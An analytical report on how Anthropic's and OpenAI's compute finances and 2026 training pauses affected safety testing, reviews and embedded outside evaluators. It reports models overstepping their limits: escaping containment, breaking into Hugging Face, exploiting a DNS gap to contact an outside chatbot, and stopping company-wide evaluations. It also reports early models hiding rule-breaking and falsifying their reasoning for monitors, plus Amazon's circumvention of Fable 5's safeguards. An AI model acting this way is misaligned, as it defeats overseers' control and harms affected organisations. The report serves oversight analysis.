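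Long contracts create a slower but much larger pressure. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of spending, Anthropic would take almost 23 years to spend that much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

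Other published totals are lower, partly because they cover fewer contracts and partly because Anthropic kept signing new ones. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion in October, while Kahn's total was as high as $750 billion because it included leased chips. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose by nearly $7 billion in the week between the two filings.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Many can cut their usage or leave at short notice, and in June customers were under contract for only about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

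Long leases give Anthropic a reason to release strong models often, because if its models fell behind for a year, customers could leave while it still had to pay for the capacity. Frequent releases can leave less time for testing overall, even if no particular launch is urgent, since three extra weeks of testing make little difference over a five-year lease. Missing a particular date is more expensive with short-term rentals.

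Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Some of the long-term capacity will come through Anthropic Direct. Under this arrangement, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The first five-year leases total $125.2 billion in rent. If the plan works, Anthropic will have fewer expensive chips held for a launch, but larger fixed costs to cover with sales.

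### How much computing went to research

Anthropic could also have served more users by taking chips from research, as OpenAI did in March 2025. Determining whether it did requires a breakdown of its compute spending, and the most widely quoted figures are inconsistent.

Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the total compute and infrastructure bill was $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion must include other spending.

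The $9.7 billion is almost certainly Anthropic's total R&D expense, which would include researchers' salaries and shares. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its costs came to about $17.0 billion. Subtracting $9.7 billion for R&D and $2.4 billion for cost of revenue would leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else, which is plausible.

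If the whole $2.4 billion was spent on computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73 percent of the compute bill, was left for all other uses. This is close to an upper limit for R&D. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that R&D took most of the bill, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. The lower limit is therefore about half the bill, and R&D compute probably cost between $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion.

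Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how Anthropic accounts for the cost of serving free users. A company can treat this as a cost of revenue or as marketing, because free use attracts paying customers. If Anthropic treats it as a cost of revenue, the $2.4 billion already includes it. If Anthropic treats it as marketing, it is part of the other $6.5 billion, which leaves less for R&D. Free users accounted for nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, so the choice can matter a lot, although Anthropic depends more on business customers.

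Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose 135 percent from a year earlier, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of revenue | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4-fold |
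| Compute not in cost of revenue, at most R&D | about $1.3 billion | about $6.5 billion | 5-fold |

Cost of revenue fell from about 44 percent of the compute bill to 27 percent. If these figures are right, Anthropic expanded research computing much faster than serving while it was short of serving capacity. It dealt with the shortage by renting more chips and earning more from each one, and the half-year accounts show no sign that it sacrificed research on a large scale. A brief transfer of chips, like OpenAI's, might still not show up in six-month figures.

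The $2.4 billion figure is somewhat doubtful because it implies that Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, compared with little more than $1 a year earlier. Better software and newer chips could have made serving much cheaper, and business customers may have paid more per token. But that is a very large improvement for one year, and a change in what Anthropic counts as cost of revenue could explain some of it.

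Outside estimates for 2025 put Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion, which add up to the $6.8 billion Epoch AI uses for the company's total spending on cloud compute that year. R&D's share was about 60 percent, within the range of 50 to 73 percent for the first half of 2026, so comparing the two periods alone can't show that the split moved towards research. The 2025 figures are also outside estimates, while the 2026 figures come from company accounts, which may define inference differently.

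A large research share is unsurprising given Anthropic's priorities. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this will be reluctant to take chips from research even when customers are waiting. Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, so the company could add chips for both research and serving users every year.

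### Software that assigns work to different chips

Renting from several suppliers only helps if the models run on all of their chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which work runs on which chips across the cloud companies. Anthropic told investors that building it took years of significant investment, and that it lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

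DeepSeek's scheduler mostly had to decide when to switch a server from one job to another. Anthropic's software also has to choose among types of chips that need different programs, so engineers have to prepare a version of each model for every type they want to use. The software can then rule out chips that have too little memory for a job, are too slow, or are too poorly connected to one another, and look for the cheapest available chips among the rest.

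A chip's cost per token depends on its speed as well as its hourly price. Suppose an older chip costs $1 an hour and generates 600 tokens a second, while a newer one costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000. A million tokens cost about 46 cents on the older chip and 56 cents on the newer one, so the software should send overnight batch jobs to the older chips. If customers need quick replies that only the newer chips can deliver, it should keep those chips for them, even though each token costs more.

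When the cheap chips are full, the software can send more work to the expensive ones. This probably helped Anthropic use SpaceX's GPUs, since its models already ran on Nvidia hardware. The software could also move flexible work off the chips best suited to a large training run. But it can't add capacity when every suitable chip is busy, and it can't split one tightly connected training run among distant data centres without slowing it down.

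Routing should make it easier to find chips for safety tests, because most automated tests only need enough connected chips to run one copy of the model. If the TPUs are busy, the same test can run on Trainium. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a software fault may affect only one version of a model. Testers who run everything on TPUs could miss a fault that customers encounter on Trainium. They can reduce this risk by repeating a sample of the tests on each type of chip, which takes much less computing than repeating all of them.

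Anthropic's suppliers can also cause delays that software can't prevent. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. Google CEO Sundar Pichai has described putting DeepMind's needs ahead of cloud customers'.

### Did the shortage change testing?

Unusually, Anthropic has published how much compute its safety work uses. It estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven R&D took about 12 percent.

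Six percent of Anthropic's research budget was still a lot of computing. If the company was spending at the second quarter's rate and half of that went to R&D, safety work used about $13 million of computing that week. At the third quarter's rate, with 73 percent going to R&D, it used about $33 million. At 1 million tokens per attempt, even the lower figure would pay for more than 4,000 tests with 5,000 attempts each, or more than 70 searches for rare behaviour with 300,000 attempts each.

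These figures make it very unlikely that Anthropic as a whole lacked the computing for ordinary release tests in July, but they don't rule out delays for a particular team. "Safety work" probably includes long-term research as well as release tests. One ordinary week also may not represent the days before a launch, when several teams want the same checkpoint at once.

It is still unclear whether the testing windows for models such as Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 were shorter when capacity was tight. The financial accounts contain only indirect evidence, and a direct answer would require the length of each window.

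One piece of that evidence is the price cuts that came with new model versions in the third quarter. If Anthropic had been holding finished models back because it couldn't serve them, it would have had little reason to encourage more use with lower prices. Testers of those models therefore probably didn't gain weeks of unplanned time from a shortage of serving capacity. The evidence is weak, because a new version may have been cheaper to run, and Anthropic may have cut its price only after enough chips arrived. (The restricted Claude Mythos Preview is a separate case.)

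Competition probably put more pressure on the schedule than idle chips did. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter that OpenAI released Astra, and Anthropic was about to go public. Each of these was a reason to release a better model soon, whether or not the company had spare chips. The short-term rentals may have added to the pressure if Anthropic had booked them for particular launches, but the accounts don't connect them with any model.

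Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to resist financial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. The legal structure allows Anthropic to delay a release but doesn't set a minimum testing time.

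Even after the chip shortage ends, testers could have less time for each model if most of the additional chips go to research that speeds up the next one. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. On 10 November it announced that it had met the definition, based on what it expected of future models.

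Anthropic has proposed a way for outsiders to follow its work more closely between releases. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could study a model during training and see whether a lack of chips was delaying its safety tests. They would already know more about the model when they received a near-final checkpoint, but they would still need time to test it.

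## How Anthropic tested and released Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. For the next nine weeks, only selected partners could use it. Anthropic cited security, but it was short of chips and the model was expensive, so some outsiders suspected that limited computing capacity was also part of the reason. If they were right, the shortage may have given testers more time.

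| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 24 February | Anthropic reviews an early version for 24 hours |
| 24 February | Staff get wide access to that version |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview |
| 29 April | A White House official opposes adding about 70 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, goes on general release; partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 goes offline |
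| 1 July | The models return |

### A day of review, then six weeks of staff use

Anthropic used to let its staff try a new model version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview did so well in those tests that the company worried about damage to its own systems, and for the first time it held a model back for a 24-hour review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen checks that specialists ran in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, tried to persuade the model to steal its own parameters, and looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders approved wider use.

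The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Once staff were using the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version posted an employee's technical material on a public web page. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, stopped all similar evaluations across the company. In rare cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

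Extra chips alone would probably not have fixed the review. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, so testers would need about 3 million sessions to be fairly sure of seeing one. If each session used a million tokens and each chip processed 1,000 tokens a second, about 35,000 chips could run those sessions in a day, or roughly 3 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

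But the sessions also have to resemble real work. Anthropic's automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions, and a small group of reviewers couldn't try as many kinds of task as the whole staff does. Anthropic also thinks the 24-hour limit led reviewers to focus on blatant failures. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs on earlier checkpoints.

The restricted release came six weeks after staff began using the model widely. Anthropic had less time than that to test a near-final version, because staff began with an early one and the company changed the training several times in response to what it saw. Anthropic has not said when it had a near-final checkpoint.

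Most of the published results come from the final version. Anthropic ran some tests on an earlier checkpoint because they take longer, including tests in which biology experts probed the model and trials in which people with biology PhDs used it to plan dangerous projects. It relied on automated tests to show that the two versions had similar abilities. The time between the final checkpoint and the release was therefore too short for the slowest tests, even though Anthropic had no public launch to prepare for.

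People's time probably limited this work more than chips did. The alignment assessment alone produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts and took many hundreds of hours of expert time. With 1,000 accelerators, Anthropic could have generated 100,000 transcripts of a million tokens each in a little over a day.

Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model before the restricted release. In one set of cyber tests, an early version became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of these groups had access.

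The date of the restricted release is disputed. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that partners had the model well before 7 April. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a risk discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that some outside pilot users had early versions. Whether a small pilot counts as a release is debatable, but if it does, less than six weeks passed before the first outside use.

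### Was the restriction about security or capacity?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. As an example, Amodei said on a panel with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that Anthropic had found about 30 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser with its previous model and almost 300 with Mythos, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*.

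Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders can't check the company's explanation against a rule. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed Astra under a written rule about models at its Critical level.

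In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson supported the security programme but suggested two additional reasons for restricting Mythos. He argued that Anthropic already had too few chips to serve its existing models well, and that offering Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay for each use, would make the shortage much worse. He also argued that keeping the model from most users would make it harder for competitors to train their own models on its answers. He cited no source inside Anthropic.

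Bloomberg reported that OpenAI cited Thompson's argument when it told investors about its advantage in computing capacity. OpenAI's statement relies on Thompson's inference, so it is not independent evidence about Anthropic's decision.

The price is also indirect evidence. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this is five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models and suggests it might reflect the real cost of serving such a large model on the hardware available before late 2026. But Anthropic has not published the model's size, and a company can also charge a high price because customers will pay it.

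The most direct claim about capacity came from the US government. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported that officials opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors.

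Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Anthropic's reply is plausible for an expansion of this size. It had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme, which had around 50 participants. If 70 more organisations used the model at the same rate, the total would be about $240 million at list prices, or around 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter. However, participants may have used more than their credits, and the model may have needed chips that were scarcer than the rest. Anthropic was also answering a question about dozens of organisations, and did not claim that it could have served Mythos to all its subscribers.

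The way Anthropic restricted access is better evidence that security mattered. Anthropic chose customers by the software they maintain and limited the kinds of work they could use the model for. A company that was only short of chips would have had no reason to do either. It could have set usage limits and sold the model to any business willing to pay $125 per million output tokens.

The June releases support the same conclusion. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, so the two probably cost about the same to serve, yet Anthropic opened only Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for giving more users access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still says that releasing models this capable to everyone carries risks.

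Limited computing capacity may have made the April decision easier. Anthropic made its first deal for SpaceX's chips in May and released Fable 5 in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Those prices were 60 percent lower than Mythos Preview's. The timing is consistent with Anthropic waiting until it had enough chips, but also with it needing nine weeks to build safeguards. No public source shows that Anthropic postponed a general release because of serving costs or a lack of chips.

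### What the extra time allowed

During the nine weeks between the two releases, partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software before models with similar abilities became widely available. By the start of the programme, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic also planned to use what it learned to design safeguards for later models.

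Fable 5 came with several safeguards. When a user asked about certain risky subjects, the system passed the question to the less capable Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could help it investigate misuse. In early data, at least 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions ran without any rerouting, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

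Anthropic continued testing Mythos and by June had found that it could write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, Axios reported. This matters because many organisations take days or weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

Restricting the release reduced the number of possible attackers, but a few people in a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme, according to Lowenkron and Anderson. The breach came to light only later.

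Two days after Fable 5's general release, Amazon gave US officials a report showing how it had got around the model's safeguards and reached some of the dangerous abilities they were meant to block. At least five other companies also called officials, and Fable 5 was offline by the following night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

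Amazon's cloud business had been a launch partner since April, so it had already had access to Mythos Preview for nine weeks. But partners had used that model for defensive work, and Fable 5's safeguards against misuse by the general public were new. Using a model for a long time teaches testers little about a filter that its developer adds just before release.

Anthropic then spent nearly three weeks on repairs. It sent engineers to Washington and, according to a US official, tried to show that it had already solved the problem. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, and that Anthropic had to make more before the models returned on 1 July. This extra testing time resulted from government pressure and came after the public had used Fable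 5 for three days.

### Risks that began before the release

Withholding a model from the public makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the model will do harm inside the company. At Anthropic, that risk began in February.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data, and work on security and model training, sometimes with little human involvement. It covers whether a model used this way might hide weaknesses in the company's code, corrupt the training data of later models, undermine safety research or copy itself elsewhere, all of which could happen even if no customer had access to it. Anthropic could leave risks from outside use out of the analysis because the release was so limited, but it still rated the overall risk as higher than for its previous models, though very low.

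A long delay can increase some of these risks. If staff spend three extra months using an unreleased model to build its successor, a fault in the model can affect the successor's code and data for three months longer. Meanwhile, few people outside the company can look for the fault.

Yet staff use also produced the best evidence about Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the worst behaviour because thousands of real tasks tested the model in ways that the 24-hour review hadn't. It then changed the training. Keeping the model away from staff for six weeks would have made Anthropic's systems safer for those weeks, but the company might have found these problems later. A compromise would be to give staff access in stages, starting with tasks that can't damage anything important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls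 the 24-hour review an important detail that others have overlooked.

### Models kept for internal use

Some models never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the improvement over Mythos 5 as noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

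If a company doesn't release a model like this publicly, it has no launch date that could cut testing short or by which it must finish testing. The deadline that matters is when staff start using the model, and the formal review of Mythos Preview before staff use lasted one day.

By November, employees were debating whether to treat all future frontier models this way. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

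The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no test results or names for most of the models, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is. But more than two dozen sources is a large number for a report like this, and neither company disputed their account in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

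The case for using a model only internally is that criminals and competitors can't use it. The company can still earn money from it by selling products that contain its work, such as software or scientific results. In April, Stratechery expected both companies to move in this direction for commercial reasons. The results can also be valuable. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

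The counterargument is that unreleased models have already caused harm, including a break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the employees think the control problem can be solved. Others want the companies to stop training new models, because a dangerous model puts the company and everyone connected to its systems at risk as soon as it exists. Many also fear that executives will put profits first.

None of the reasons Mills reports for keeping models internal concerns serving costs or a shortage of chips. Capacity could still affect the choice. When chips are scarce, a company loses less by withholding a model because it can use the chips for research instead of serving the public. But it then has more reason to give the model to its researchers quickly, which puts pressure on the review before internal use. A delay reduces that risk only if it comes before staff get the model. As an example, Anthropic's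 spokesperson said the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow time for more security.

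## What OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 did to testing

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work that was already under way, in the summer and again in September, whereas Anthropic's delay came before pretraining began. The September halt stopped safety tests as well as training, so it did not give testers the extra time that a training pause might.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its strongest models could run code or reach the internet |
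| 7 August | Restricted work on Astra to more secure systems |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September – 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models |

### The summer restrictions

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. Tests of hacking and programming need a model to run code, so the pause almost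 certainly interrupted some safety tests as well as training.

The same post announced the two-week pause, which covered reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense and gave no start or end date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July, which may mean the wider stop after the break-in. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

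The pauses probably helped some testing. OpenAI was using the smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards before starting the largest one. It was also moving safety and alignment work to the new secure systems ahead of other research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was devoting more compute to understanding how its models reason and act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had shifted resources towards safety, but neither article gave an amount.

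Many Astra jobs were still waiting for secure systems on 18 August, 16 days before the model's release, and OpenAI did not say how many were tests. Astra's release date moved, but Apollo Research still had only three days with a near-final version.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The computing used to investigate the break-in was probably a small part of that cost. Experts told Fortune it cost between $4 million and $15 million, less than three hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

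The new monitoring also makes some tests slower. It covers every evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. It adds roughly 20 percent overhead, so a test that used to take 14 hours would take about 17 on the same chips. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. False alarms could be common in tests where the model's task is to attack computers.

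Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic instead moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.

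### The September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model training on a task that involved searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

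OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The dates come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the halt until 25 September, and Condon writes that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents that day. Some work may therefore have continued until then, in which case the full halt lasted about six days instead of eleven.

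Serving continued. 北京商报 reported that the halt did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's service for developers.

OpenAI has not disclosed what it did with the affected chips during the September halt. In August, researchers had moved most of the chips freed from Astra to other models within a week. They had fewer options in September because the halt covered all of the most capable models. OpenAI could have used the chips to train smaller models, serve customers or test its repairs, or left them idle.

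OpenAI also has not said whether the September halt moved any release date. Its *Safety* news page lists a document for an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, six days after the halt ended. If the halt covered these models, testers lost up to 11 of the 17 days before that date. But Sol and Luna may not have counted among the "most capable models", and their testers may have worked throughout the halt.

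OpenAI will not resume training the model that contacted the chatbot. It plans to start a new run with additional alignment work, so any tests of the old run's checkpoints will be a poor guide to the new model.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Being able to stop a single job this quickly may reduce OpenAI's need to stop all of them, including tests.

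### Why a training pause need not add testing time

If training stops before testers receive a near-final checkpoint, the testing window hasn't started yet, and the halt only delays its start.

Suppose a company expects to finish training a model on 1 October and release it on 22 October, leaving testers 21 days. An 11-day halt in training could affect the testers in several ways.

| Timing and scope of the halt | Testing days if the release date stays | Testing days if the release moves back 11 days |
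|---|---|---|
| Training stops before the checkpoint is ready | 10 | 21 |
| Training of other models stops after testers get the checkpoint | 21 | 32 |
| Training and testing both stop after testers get the checkpoint | 10 | 21 |

Testers gain time in only one of the six cases, when they already have the checkpoint, their tests continue, and the company postpones the release. Astra's delay in August came closest to this. The September halt stopped evaluation, so at best, testers lost no days on a model already in testing.

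A halt also occupies the engineers who secure the test systems and the safety staff who investigate an incident, and they may be the same people who would otherwise run tests.

Repairs can still improve later tests, even if they add no days of testing. The model that escaped on 20 September asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. A model that can do this during an evaluation may get a score that doesn't reflect its own abilities.

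### OpenAI's research pace and its chief scientist's call for a slowdown

OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, but it still expects its research to speed up. On 6 September, three days after releasing Astra, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). People still had to step in at least once in most of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

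Faster research could leave testers less time for each model unless OpenAI deliberately slows down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for such a slowdown on the same day in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. He also wants companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies.

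Kahn points out a tension in Pachocki's argument. Pachocki also thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, and if everyone accepts that reason, slowdowns will be short.

Competition also makes pauses harder. OpenAI has said that pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. This gives OpenAI a reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, and it is probably right that a company acting alone will find long pauses difficult.

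### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI paused training in 2026 after security incidents, so testers couldn't plan around the pauses. The company's November report instead describes safety reviews at fixed points in a model's life, which OpenAI divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage.

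| Move | Main checks beforehand | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model; replays of past coding work | The model can reach the internet, internal Slack messages and OpenAI's source code |
| From staff use to release | More safety tests, automated attacks and a look back at alerts from staff use; outside tests for the most capable models | Many more people use the model, and some try to misuse it |

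During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than ordinary use. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A release test with a single agent could miss risks that appear only in large groups.

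OpenAI would like another check even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the September halt, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

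Fixed reviews protect testing better than spare time between training runs. If the next run slips by ten days, testers may get ten extra days, but if it starts on time, they get none. Researchers can also claim the spare chips for something else. With a fixed review, the model has to wait for the tests, so if testing runs ten days over, the model reaches staff or customers ten days later, unless managers accept weaker evidence.

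That exception is a serious weakness, because a required review can still be short. 日本時事新聞 mentions no minimum length for OpenAI's reviews. It reports that a board committee oversees the process and that an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, which suggests that the group doesn't always do so. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before staff use lasted 24 hours and missed the most worrying behaviour. OpenAI could pass a model after a three-day outside test if its managers thought the evidence was good enough.

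### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have traditionally received a model shortly before its release. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each arranged for some evaluators to work inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

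The terms differ a good deal, even within OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Training, evaluations and staff use, within agreed limits | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
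| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Apollo can explain the limits of its work | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for models trying to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and that the staff involved need OpenAI's approval.

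Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders may therefore learn directly whether a lack of chips or time limited the work, which has rarely happened with earlier tests.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and these models can do harm without being released, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has oversight of the company, but not to the public.

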